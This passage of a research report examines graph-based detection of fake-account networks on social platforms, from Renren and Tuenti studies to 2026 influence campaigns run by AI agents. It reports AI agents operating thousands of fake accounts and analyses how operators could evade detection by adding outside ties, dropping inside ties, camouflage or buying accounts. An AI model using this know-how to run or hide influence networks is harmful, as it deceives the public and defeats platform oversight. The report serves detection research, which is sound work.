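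The study provides strong evidence about crude, repetitive accounts but little about AI-run ones, because the rule misses accounts that reword each message. It also doesn't divide the 734,173 accounts into networks, so it can't show whether one operator ran them or thousands did. Tying together every pair of accounts that posted the same text would be impractical at this scale, since a single text shared by 100,000 accounts would create about five billion ties.

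Direct ties might help here. More than half of the flagged accounts' mentions went to other flagged accounts, compared with about 5% for other Chinese-language users. Flagged accounts that sent at least 1,000 mentions mentioned a median of only nine different accounts. A graph of these mentions would have far fewer ties than one based on repeated text, and extraction or seed expansion could be used to search it for separate networks.

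## What have fake-account networks looked like on real platforms?

Extraction and seed expansion can only find fake accounts that have ties to each other. Two studies from around 2011 looked at whether fakes have such ties, using friendship graphs provided by the social networks' owners. Their results were almost opposite. On Renren, in China, most fakes had no ties to other fakes and plenty to ordinary users. On Tuenti, in Spain, there were large clusters of fakes with few ties to ordinary users. These accounts predate modern language models, but the companies that exposed AI-assisted networks in 2026 published much less about who was friends with whom.

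### Scattered fakes on Renren

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts banned by Renren, a social network with 120 million users where both people had to agree to a friendship. Many of the fakes spread advertising, so their operators wanted as many real friends as possible and gave the accounts complete profiles with photos of attractive young people. In a sample of 1,000 fakes, strangers accepted only 26% of their friend requests, compared with 79% for ordinary users, but the fakes made up for this by sending a great many requests.

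The paper gives both 70% and 80% as the share of fakes that had no tie to another fake. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, 98% of which had fewer than ten members. The largest group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 ties among them and 9,848,881 attack edges, which are ties between a fake account and an ordinary one. Its members had on average about four fake friends and 155 ordinary ones, and the group's conductance was 0.97.

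Yang and colleagues report that attack edges outnumbered inside ties in every group, and conclude that the community-based detectors of the time would have found none of the groups. Extraction doesn't need inside ties to outnumber attack edges. A group with equal numbers of both has a conductance of 1/3, and extraction found the hidden community in the 500-node graph at a conductance of 0.48. But the largest Renren group had 73 attack edges for every inside tie. Its λ, Hajek and colleagues' measure of how clearly a group stands out, would be about 0.18 if ordinary users had 100 friends each. Methods that classify accounts by their surroundings need a λ of about 0.37, even in a random graph, where there are no families or school classes that could be mistaken for the group.

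Most of the ties between fakes also seem to have been accidental. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 fakes from the largest group and sorted each one's friendships by date. An operator linking accounts on purpose would probably do it all at once, before approaching strangers, but only a handful of the accounts showed such a run of fake friends. The rest became friends with other fakes at random points in their history.

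The likely cause is the operators' software. Three popular tools for running fake accounts on Renren were advertised as searching the friendship graph for popular users, who are more willing to accept requests from strangers. Successful fakes are also popular, and fakes accept nearly every request, so the tools sometimes linked fakes to each other without the operators knowing. Some of the groups may have contained accounts from rival operators.

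The fakes in the second-largest group shared many of their ordinary friends, which Yang and colleagues don't discuss. The group's 631 fakes had over a million attack edges, but these led to only 21,014 ordinary users, so each of those users was friends with about 50 of the fakes on average. Two fakes that each picked about 1,650 friends at random from this pool would have about 130 in common, compared with almost none if they had picked from the whole platform. A graph linking accounts that share friends could therefore have exposed the group, even though its members averaged fewer than four ties to each other. This method would have worked less well on the largest group, whose ordinary friends were tied to an average of only 1.5 of its members.

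### Clusters on Tuenti

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe a method called SybilRank and its use on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. Their graph, from August 2011, had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion ties, or about 250 friends per account. SybilRank starts from trusted accounts, like the method of Alvisi and colleagues, but its random walk never jumps back to them:

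1. Divide the graph into communities with Louvain, inspect a few accounts in each by hand, and share out a fixed amount of "trust" among those that prove genuine.
2. Let every account split its trust equally among its friends. Repeat this about log n times, where n is the number of accounts.
3. Divide each account's trust by its number of ties and rank the accounts by the result.
4. Inspect accounts by hand, beginning at the bottom of the ranking.

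The ranking is useful because the process stops after a few rounds. Suppose the triangle A-B-C from the earlier example is genuine, D-E-F is fake, and all the trust starts at A. After three rounds, A, B and C have between 0.08 and 0.15 units of trust per tie, and D, E and F have 0.03 each. If the rounds continued, trust would spread through the tie between C and D until all six accounts had the same amount per tie, 1/14.

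Before running the method, Cao and colleagues removed the ties of accounts with extremely many friends, because some of these were carefully maintained fakes with many links to real accounts. They also excluded the newest accounts, since real newcomers have few friends and would have ranked low.

Cao and colleagues inspected the 2,000 lowest accounts in SybilRank's ranking of Tuenti users, and all were fake. They then inspected 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000. Nearly 100% of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. By comparison, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported to Tuenti were fake. Cao and colleagues estimate that staff would need 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes by checking the lowest 200,000 accounts, compared with 10,300 hours to find as many through user reports. This is direct evidence that a graph method can work on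 a real platform, though the fakes were of an older kind and SybilRank ranks accounts rather than extracting a group.

The lowest-ranked 50,000 accounts formed many separate clusters, and few were isolated. Hundreds of them were in each of the ten largest communities that Louvain found. A partition alone would therefore have grouped these fakes with ordinary users.

Three of the larger clusters looked like trees, in which accounts branch off from one another without closing any triangles. A tree of 1,000 accounts has 999 ties, so its members average just under two inside ties. With 200 attack edges, its conductance would be 0.09, which is low enough that a sweep could pick it out. But the adjusted score of Zhao and colleagues mostly ranks groups by their members' average number of inside ties, so it would rank almost any group of Tuenti friends above the tree. CohortRecovery, which deletes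 ties that belong to too few triangles, would delete the whole tree. Cao and colleagues also report dense ties among the fakes, which extraction would handle better, but they don't give the number of ties in any cluster.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Renren | Tuenti |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Anyone | People whom a member had invited |
| Fakes studied | 667,723 banned accounts | The 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts |
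| How the researchers or company found them | Behaviour, for about 100,000; the company's earlier methods for the rest | Few paths from trusted accounts |
| Ties to other fakes | None for 70% to 80% | Some for nearly all |
| Number of friends | About 160 on average in the largest group | Ten or fewer for 80% |

Cao and colleagues suggest that the rule for joining explains the difference. Every new account on Tuenti had at least one friend, the member who invited it. An operator who used each fake to invite the next few would also produce the tree shapes the researchers saw. The purpose of the accounts probably explains less, because most of the fakes SybilRank caught were spammers too.

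How the fakes were found may matter just as much. About 100,000 of the Renren fakes came from a detector built by Yang and colleagues. It looked for accounts that sent many friend requests, had most of them turned down, and had friends who didn't know each other. In the researchers' test sample, the clustering coefficient, which measures how often an account's friends are also friends with each other, averaged 0.0006 for fakes and 0.0386 for ordinary users. A tight ring of fakes would have passed as ordinary on at least two of these tests, since its members would accept each other's requests and have many friends in common. So the detector was likely to miss the networks that extraction could find.

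This can't explain the whole result, because Renren found the other 560,000 or so fakes with methods it had used since 2008. The paper gives few details of those methods, so they may or may not have had a similar bias.

SybilRank has the opposite bias. A fake with 155 real friends would receive trust from them and rank among ordinary users. Tuenti had fakes like this. Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%, which Cao and colleagues attributed to fakes with many real friends. They also estimated the total number of fakes on Tuenti, but the company didn't let them publish it. If 1% of the remaining 11 million accounts were fake, that would be another 110,000.

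The method also weakens quickly as attack edges increase. Cao and colleagues prove that if attack edges are placed at random and the genuine part of the graph mixes quickly, the number of fakes that outrank genuine users is at most of order g log n, where g is the number of attack edges. On Tuenti, log n is about 16. Ignoring constant factors, the bound therefore exceeds the total number of fakes, and guarantees nothing, once there is more than about one attack edge for every 16 fakes. In a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook accounts and 5,000 fakes, 1,500 attack edges, or 0.3 per fake, lowered the AUC to about 0.7. The Renren accounts had a far higher ratio of attack edges to fakes.

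Both platforms probably had some fakes of each kind. Neither study can show which kind was more common overall, and an AI-run network could follow either pattern.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2026, the New York Times reported on some of the first influence campaigns in which AI agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the campaigns ran thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced them to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private firms in Israel. The summary doesn't include the evidence behind these attributions or indicate whether anyone examined the ties between the accounts.

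These campaigns fit the definition of AI-run accounts better than anything else disclosed in 2026. In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. The campaigns may be consistent with that view, since thousands of accounts is a modest number for a large platform and people presumably still chose the campaigns' goals.

Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, said that the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to autonomous agents based on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts were operational. According to the investigation, the accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research into how people could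 misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

Bought accounts can have different creation dates, so a filter based on age could miss many of them. They may also come with friends from a previous owner, which would add ties to accounts outside the network. When agents comment on other people's posts, they create ties to ordinary users rather than to each other. A coordination graph might still connect the agents if many of them commented on the same posts. But any method that relies on shared messages could split a network that posts on both sides of an issue into two opposing groups.

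### Networks that platforms removed

X announced in August 2026 that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that only 200 of them posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate over AI and energy policy. Their subjects included electricity prices, strain on the grid and the profits of data-centre companies.

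X doesn't appear to have published how it found the farm, how the farm's accounts were connected or whether language models ran them. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, lists the kinds of evidence that platforms have and outside researchers lack: IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. These records can link accounts that never interact in public. DiResta notes that they may show which country a network operates from without showing who runs it.

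A search limited to accounts that post about data centres could easily have missed the farm. If each of the farm's accounts had 50 ties to other members, spread evenly, each of the 200 that posted about data centres would have had an average of only 0.05 ties to the rest of the 200.

DiResta also describes six older networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections and linked to China and Iran. They produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. DiResta cites this as a sign that the networks had little impact. It also means that the fake accounts hadn't liked most of each other's tweets, so a graph of likes would have contained few ties inside the networks.

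Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes operations that the company removed mainly in the first half of the year. Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some form, ranging from little more than a profile photo to an automated system for producing content. Meta had not yet seen criminals or influence operators use autonomous agents extensively.

The table shows four of the networks. The figures for the Iranian one come from Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of the report. The last column assumes that a network's accounts, Pages and groups were all tied to each other, and that its only outside ties were one for each follower Meta counted.

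| Origin and target | Accounts, Pages and groups | Followers | Lowest possible conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia; EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 | 0.76 |
| Russia; Armenian election | 51 | 20,000 | 0.89 |
| Russia; Moldova, US, Ukraine and several African countries | 144 | 8,900 | 0.30 |
| Iran; US politics | 35 | 79,400 | 0.99 |

Three of the four would therefore have had high conductance even with every possible inside tie. The Iranian accounts posed as American activists, students and graphic designers, and had so many followers that a search for well-separated groups would have missed them. Plain W is less sensitive to followers, but it would have ranked the network no higher than any 35 people who all know each other. There seems to be no public record of whether these accounts followed each other.

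Meta says it removes influence networks for deceptive behaviour rather than for what they post, and that it uses both automated and manual detection. It also looks for accounts and Pages connected to networks it removed earlier. This resembles seed expansion from known members, though the connections don't have to be ties in the social graph. For example, Meta linked two Russian operations partly because they had hired the same contractor. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, was the first to report on the fictitious research institute that ran the Moldovan operation's opinion surveys, but Meta doesn't say whether that report led it to the accounts.

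The largest networks in the report either ran scams or were mostly inactive. One consisted of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they were older. Another had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud, and a third had 5,000 Instagram accounts in Uganda that impersonated charities.

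Meta says it found these scam networks through coordination patterns, structural anomalies or information from partners, not through analysis of content alone. "Structural anomalies" could mean patterns in the social graph or similarities in the accounts' registration details. The dormant accounts posted nothing, so a coordination graph would have had little data on them. If they also had no friends, no form of community detection could have found them before someone used them.

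### Evidence from AI companies

Companies that provide language models can see what operators ask for, even when the operators hide their activity on social platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations, one from Russia targeting Latin America and one from Iran, that used ChatGPT to support fake organisations and journalists.

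The Russian operation ran a front called the Social Research Center through an invented person, Mia Clark. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior rather than campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports gave OpenAI a description of the operation in the operators' own words. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not explained what first drew its attention to these users.

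Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian centre hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published seems to have been their own research. Such employees have real friends and colleagues, so their accounts would look ordinary in a social graph, and extraction would probably have found little. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in the press under false names. It also posted comments in bulk, which might have left a pattern detectable in a coordination graph.

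Other cases combined a provider's logs with evidence from elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators found a description of a covert campaign in a user's ChatGPT activity and matched it to public posts. An investigation into a Cambodian scam ring began with a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write posts against American data centres in the voices of invented Americans. The 200 accounts on X posted about the same subject, but no public evidence shows that the two groups belonged to the same operation. If they did, a list of the posts ChatGPT wrote could have given X seed accounts from which to search for the rest.

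Operators can avoid this kind of exposure by downloading an open model and running it privately, so that the developer has no record of their requests. The campaigns in the New York Times investigation used open Chinese models, so they may have left no such logs. If so, an investigator would have to rely on outside intelligence and the accounts' activity on the platforms.

AI companies' logs also reveal activity that involves no AI-run accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. This drafting would not appear in a graph of social media accounts.

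### The networks that nobody caught

All of these examples come from networks that someone detected, so they overrepresent the kinds that detectors are good at finding. If a platform had 100 tightly knit fake networks and 100 loose ones, and a detector found 90 of the tight ones and 10 of the loose ones, 90% of the networks in the resulting dataset would be tightly knit, compared with half on the platform. A researcher who tested extraction on this dataset would overestimate how often it works. With a detector like the one on Renren, which is more likely to flag accounts whose friends don't know each other, the researcher would underestimate it.

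Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations among other abuses of Claude, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. AI companies can report only on people who used their models, and platforms may keep quiet about detection methods they still want to use. There is no public account of graph structure exposing any of the influence operations disclosed in 2026, but graph methods may still have played a part, since X and Meta say so little about how they find these operations.

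Outside researchers used to be able to check such things themselves. According to DiResta, platforms often gave them data on removed accounts, and the Stanford Internet Observatory alone published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. If platforms released similar data on the networks of 2026, including the ties between the accounts and a sample of the ordinary users around them, researchers could test extraction directly on accounts run by language models.

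## What happens when operators choose their accounts' ties to avoid detection?

An operator decides which of their accounts follow each other and partly controls which ordinary users those accounts befriend. An operator who understands detection can use this control to violate the stochastic block model's assumptions that ties are independent and groups are fixed, for example by placing every tie according to one plan or buying accounts that already belong to ordinary communities. The operator can also leave out most of the ties between their own accounts, which would otherwise make the group denser than its surroundings.

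Most studies of how well detection works against evasion add simulated fake accounts to real graphs or look at older accounts that sold follows and reviews. None of the studies in this section tested detection on AI-run accounts.

In the most extreme case, an attacker takes over existing accounts and keeps their ties as they were. Alvisi and colleagues point out that this leaves the graph unchanged, so no method that uses only ties can detect the takeover. Buying old accounts, as IntelEye did, has nearly the same effect until the accounts begin to promote each other or the same people.

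### Adding outside ties or removing inside ones

The table returns to the network of 1,000 accounts on a platform of a million, and compares it with two altered versions.

| Ties per member | Conductance | W | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 inside, 50 outside | 0.50 | 0.04995 | 49.90 million |
| 50 inside, 500 outside | 0.91 | 0.04950 | 49.45 million |
| 5 inside, 50 outside | 0.91 | 0.00495 | 4.95 million |

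Both changes raise conductance to 0.91, but the extraction scores fall sharply only when the operator removes inside ties. Outside ties hardly affect W on such a large platform. Each member would need about 50,000 outside ties to bring W down to zero through those ties alone. ESSC's test also still detects the group. If ordinary accounts have 100 ties each, a member with 550 ties would have about three to the group by chance, but it actually has 50.

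The network with 500 outside ties is still hard to extract because ordinary communities with more inside ties per member come out first. With only five inside ties per member, it would rank below almost any group whose members each have six.

Extra outside ties hurt a search more when it starts from a known member. They reduce the share of that account's neighbours who belong to the network from half to one in eleven. Suppose again that ordinary ties form at random, and that the investigator flags every account sharing at least two neighbours with the known member. This still catches about three-quarters of the network, but it now flags about 2,700 ordinary accounts instead of about 30. Requiring three shared neighbours cuts the false alarms to about 70 and still catches half of the network. Real friendships would make these numbers worse. With five inside ties per member, the approach fails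 because two members hardly ever have a fellow member in common.

### Defences that start from a trusted account

Much of the research on adaptive operators is about Sybil defences that start from a trusted account. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared four of them: SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp. All four in effect rank accounts by how well connected they are to the trusted account, although the methods look very different.

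On a simulated graph with two communities of 256 accounts, the four methods' rankings had little in common except that each put the trusted account's own community first. The researchers found the same pattern in two real networks and concluded that all four methods work by detecting the local community around the trusted account, much as seed expansion does. An ordinary community detection method, which greedily adds whichever account gives the lowest conductance, did about as well as the four.

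These defences therefore work best when all ordinary users form a single community. To test this, Viswanath and colleagues attached 256 fakes to 512 ordinary accounts with 40 ties. They then rewired the ordinary accounts into two increasingly separate communities, keeping everyone's number of ties the same. The accuracy of all four methods fell nearly to chance. In eight real networks with simulated fakes attached, the methods did much worse where ordinary users formed clearer communities and honest strangers looked as distant as fakes, though the fakes did nothing to cause this. The correlation between modularity (how clearly a network divides into communities) and AUC was −0.81.

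The results were worse still when the fakes could choose where to attach. Viswanath and colleagues kept the number of attack edges the same but placed them among the accounts closest to the trusted one. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the AUC fell to 0.5 and then well below it, where the defences tended to rank fakes as more trustworthy than real students. An attacker would need a rough idea of which accounts the platform trusts, so a platform could make this attack harder by keeping its trusted accounts secret and choosing them from many communities.

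### How many attack edges it takes to look normal

Alvisi and colleagues asked which property of a social graph is hardest to fake. In their model, the attacker builds an exact copy of the ordinary graph out of fake accounts, then tries to add as many attack edges as the ordinary graph has ties. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, which represents the strength of the attack.

Most properties offer little protection. The copy has the right distribution of friend counts without a single attack edge, and one edge is enough to keep the longest distance between any two accounts from more than doubling. The clustering coefficient drops only by a constant factor, which is hard to notice because it varies so much between real networks. Conductance is more demanding. If the ordinary graph has m ties and its best-separated group has conductance φ, the attacker needs about

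φ × m × log(1/φ)

attack edges to keep the conductance of the combined graph at about the same level.

Alvisi and colleagues tested this on a Facebook network from New Orleans with 63,392 accounts, 816,886 ties and an estimated conductance φ of 0.020. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 64,000 attack edges, or one per fake account. In the simulation, an attack of strength 0.01 created 8,119 attack edges and lowered the conductance to 0.005, a clear warning sign. An attack of strength 0.1 created 81,434 attack edges, and the conductance returned to 0.020.

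The fakes were still well separated at that point, with a conductance of about 0.047 as a group, but the graph contained ordinary groups with 0.020, so the fakes no longer stood out. To hide from a search for low conductance, a fake network only has to be less separate than the most separate ordinary groups. The network of 1,000 accounts meets that condition with the original 50 outside ties per account.

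Seed expansion from a trusted account worked fairly well against these attacks. Alvisi and colleagues ran the method of Andersen and colleagues from ten random ordinary accounts at attack strengths from 0.01 to 0.1. Its ranking got worse gradually and was still fairly accurate at 0.1. At 0.05, it did about as well as SybilLimit did at 0.01. But these fakes were easy to detect in one respect, because even in the strongest attack they had about 20 ties to each other for every attack edge.

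In another test, with 10,000 fakes and 50,000 attack edges, both seed expansion and the greedy method were almost perfect. Yet the same greedy method enters the strip of fake accounts described earlier, which needs only two attack edges. A method's success against fakes with randomly placed ties is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an operator who knows which method the platform uses.

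Alvisi and colleagues also simulated the pattern found on Renren, where most fakes had no ties to each other and many to ordinary users. They measured the AUC of five methods:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | 0.44 |
| Seed expansion (Andersen and colleagues) | 0.37 |
| Greedy expansion | 0.34 |

All five did worse than chance. A likely reason is that a fake account with friends across the network is closer to the trusted account than an honest person in a distant community is. Reversing the rankings would help against these fakes but fail against tightly clustered ones, and a platform may have both.

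### A score that camouflage can't lower

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a method for operators who add ties to make fake accounts look normal, which they call camouflage. They had in mind businesses that sell followers or reviews. The graph has two sides, such as the accounts that follow and the accounts they follow, and the fakes have many ties to the customers who paid for them. For a set S of accounts from both sides, the score is

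g(S) = (total weight of the ties inside S) / (number of accounts in S).

A tie to an account with d followers has weight 1/log(d + 5), so a follow counts for less if its target is popular.

The search starts with every account in the set. It removes accounts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal leaves the highest score, until none are left. It then returns the highest-scoring set it produced along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set scores at least half as high as the best possible one. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of ties.

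Camouflage can't lower the score of a fake group. If a fake follows a celebrity who isn't a customer, the new tie lies outside the group and isn't counted in the score. The weights inside the group don't change, because they depend on how many followers each customer has. If they depended on how many accounts each fake follows, the operator could lower them by having the fakes follow more accounts. Extraction is nearly as well protected on a large platform.

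The guarantee lets the operator know the whole graph and the detection method, and add any amount of camouflage. It also assumes that at least a share λ of each customer's followers are fake, because customers want a noticeable boost. A group of m₀ fakes and n₀ customers can then have at most

2(m₀ + n₀) × g* × log(m₀/λ + 5)

ties between them without detection, where g* is the score of the set that the search returns. In data from the travel site TripAdvisor, with λ = 0.5, 50 fake reviewers serving between 100 and 1,000 businesses would have to leave out more than 98% of the possible reviews to stay under this limit.

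The limit isn't very sensitive to λ. If 50 fakes made up one in a thousand of each customer's followers instead of half, the limit would rise by a factor of about 2.3. It depends much more on g*, which is high on platforms whose ordinary users form very dense groups, so fakes can hide more easily there. Hooi and colleagues say that a fake group much less dense than the densest ordinary ones is unlikely to be caught.

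A test of the method added 200 fake reviewers and 200 fake products to a sample of Amazon reviews. It covered four cases: no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, and hijacked accounts that kept their real reviews. The F1 score was above 0.95 in all four once the fakes had posted at least 4% of the possible fake reviews. Of the four cases, the hijacked accounts most resemble accounts bought by an influence operation.

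The method also found a suspicious group in a 2009 Twitter graph of 41.7 million users. The group consisted of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible ties between the two sets present. The researchers checked a sample by hand without knowing which accounts the method had flagged. They judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar follower counts. This evidence comes from a real platform, but it concerns purchased followers rather than accounts that spread a message.

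Operators can also spread their activity more thinly. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that Hooi and colleagues' method weakens when fake accounts act less in step. The paper describes a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in which 3 million fakes followed 20 accounts. Only about three in a million of the possible ties within the group existed, close to the level among ordinary users. Nearly all the pairs in such a group consist of two fakes, which presumably had no reason to follow each other. A coordination graph linking accounts with the same unusual follows might have exposed the fakes more easily.

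An influence network may not have customers in this sense. If it promotes a few obscure accounts, those accounts play the same role and the guarantee could apply. If its accounts mainly reply to ordinary users in many different conversations, there may be no dense group to find.

### Combining signals

Alvisi and colleagues recommend using several simple checks together, so that evading one check makes another more likely to catch the account. They cite the Renren detector, which flagged an account if strangers accepted fewer than half of its friend requests and fewer than 1% of the pairs of its friends were connected. It caught more than 98% of the fakes in the test and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of ordinary users, though a rate of 0.5% would mean about 5,000 false alarms on a platform of a million.

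Fakes can improve their acceptance rate by sending requests to each other, but this creates the inside ties that extraction and seed expansion rely on. Alvisi and colleagues calculate that if ordinary users accept 10% of requests from fakes, each fake can avoid being flagged only if it has at least seven ties to other fakes for every attack edge. A network built this way would have a conductance of at most 1/8.

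This check works less well if strangers often accept the fake accounts' requests. At Renren's acceptance rate of 26%, about two inside ties per attack edge would be enough to pass. An AI-run account that could persuade more than half of the strangers it approached would pass without any inside ties.

Viswanath and colleagues (2010) suggest that activity could help separate real friendships from weak ones. People may accept requests from strangers, but they exchange messages with only some of their friends. Removing ties without any activity would therefore remove many of the easily made ties that help hide an operator's accounts. But AI-run accounts can keep many conversations going at once, so this may not remove their ties.

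A platform can also limit what fakes gain without identifying them. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil tolerance in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. In SumUp, for example, a vote counts only if a path of ties with enough unused credit connects the voter to the account that collects the votes. Each vote uses up credit along its path. If 1,000 fakes share only 50 attack edges, and each edge carries one vote, at most 50 of their votes count.

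A platform might count likes or reposts in a similar way when it decides what to recommend. Nobody would lose an account because of a false alarm, although some genuine votes might not count. But the 1,000-account network has 50,000 attack edges in its original form, so all 1,000 of its votes could be counted. Sybil tolerance, like most Sybil detection, assumes that an operator can't befriend an unlimited number of ordinary users.

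### Guarantees for graphs with altered ties

Theorists have studied how well an algorithm can recover communities from a block model after someone tampers with the graph. Most of this work uses two communities of similar size. Two members of the same community have a tie with probability a/n, and two members of different communities with probability b/n, where n is the number of accounts. Doing better than guessing is possible only if

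(a − b)² > 2(a + b),

a limit called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. If accounts have five ties on average, for example, more than about 3.6 of them must be to members of the same community.

*How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (Moitra, Perry and Wein, 2015) shows that even changes that seem helpful can make communities harder to detect. The adversary in the paper may only add ties within communities and remove ties between them. Just above the threshold, it can still make recovery impossible for any algorithm by removing certain paths that lead from one community to the other and straight back. Such a path is evidence that the accounts at its two ends belong to the same community, even though each of its ties crosses between communities.

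Moitra and colleagues also show that algorithms based on semidefinite programming, an optimization technique, can withstand any number of helpful changes if the communities are distinct enough. But an operator who wants to hide a network would not restrict themselves to helpful changes.

Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, consider an adversary much more like the operator of a fake network. It chooses a fraction ε of the accounts and controls all their ties. With 1,000 accounts on a platform of a million, it could create almost a billion ties. Their algorithm mislabels at most a share of accounts of order

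ε + e^(−C/2), where C = (√a − √b)²,

leaving out small corrections. The second term is close to the lowest error possible when nobody has tampered with the graph.

The guarantee also allows for unlimited helpful changes elsewhere in the graph. But each community must be a fixed share of the platform, and the algorithm needs a, b, ε and the communities' approximate sizes as inputs.

A common way to improve a rough answer is to give each account the label that most of its neighbours have. Liu and Moitra point out that an adversary can arrange its ties so that this step spoils a good initial answer. Their algorithm instead searches the whole graph for large sets of accounts that have too much influence on other accounts' labels, and corrects for them.

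The main limitation for an investigator is that the fakes count as corruption the algorithm must tolerate, rather than as a community it recovers. If fakes make up 0.1% of accounts, the error term ε allows at least 0.1% of accounts to be mislabeled, so the guarantee holds even if the algorithm mislabels every fake. The guarantee covers recovery of the ordinary communities, which could help an investigator recognize innocent groups, but it doesn't cover finding the fake network.

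Later work mostly lowers the signal that such algorithms need. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that beats guessing at any signal above the threshold when an adversary controls a small constant fraction of accounts. *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (2025) notes that for k communities, Liu and Moitra's guarantee requires a signal that grows with the 102nd power of k, which is very far above the threshold.

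The algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues works everywhere above the threshold even when a small fraction of ties are altered, but it doesn't allow for unlimited helpful changes. It first uses semidefinite programming to get a rough answer that the altered ties can't distort much, then refines it with belief propagation. The fraction of altered ties it tolerates depends on how distinct the communities are and how close to the best accuracy the user wants to get.

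The clique algorithm of Guruswami and Wang looks for a small hidden group, but it needs the group's outside ties to be random. None of these guarantees covers a small network whose operator chooses both its inside and outside ties.

### What hiding costs the operator

In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) studied people who want to avoid network analysis, including terrorists and activists who fear their government. They tested a simple strategy in which a group drops some ties between its members and adds some ties to outsiders, both chosen at random. The test graphs included three terrorist networks, parts of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and simulated networks.

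The researchers ran seven community detection algorithms before and after the changes. Each test began with a group that the algorithm had identified perfectly. They then measured how widely the algorithm scattered the members across groups and how many outsiders it placed with them. The strategy's effectiveness varied by algorithm and was lowest against Infomap, which looks for groups where a random walker tends to stay for a long time.

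All seven algorithms divide the whole graph, so the study doesn't test extraction. The 1,000-account example suggests that extraction would be vulnerable to the dropped ties but much less to the added ones. *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) proposes a way to hide a group without changing any account's number of ties.

Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a community has drawbacks. Adding a tie to an outsider requires that person's consent, and removing a tie inside the community loses whatever purpose it served. They found that individuals who hid their importance could often keep or even increase their influence, but they didn't measure how much influence a community loses by hiding.

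Raising outside ties from 50 to 500 for each of 1,000 accounts would require 450,000 new friends. At Renren's acceptance rate, that would take roughly 1.7 million requests, and the nearly 1.3 million that failed would themselves be a warning sign. On platforms where anyone can follow anyone, fake accounts can add ties without permission. But following people doesn't give an account an audience, and an investigator can ignore follows that nobody returns.

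Removing inside ties has a different drawback. In the original network, a member's post can reach the author's 50 outside contacts directly, and up to 2,500 more people if the author's 50 fellow members repost it. Without inside ties, the operator can still reach up to 50,000 people by having all 1,000 accounts post the message themselves. But so many accounts posting the same message would leave traces that a coordination graph could pick up, unless the operator also varies what they say and when.

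Inside ties also make new accounts look established, because fellow members can supply followers and likes before any real user does. An operator who gives up these ties has to win followers and likes from ordinary users. This used to take a lot of human work, and language models could greatly reduce that work. Viswanath and colleagues wrote in 2010 that it was an open question whether ties to ordinary users are hard to get on any online social network. The studies here don't measure how easily AI-run accounts can get them.

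## Do campaigns written by language models still leave a cluster to extract?

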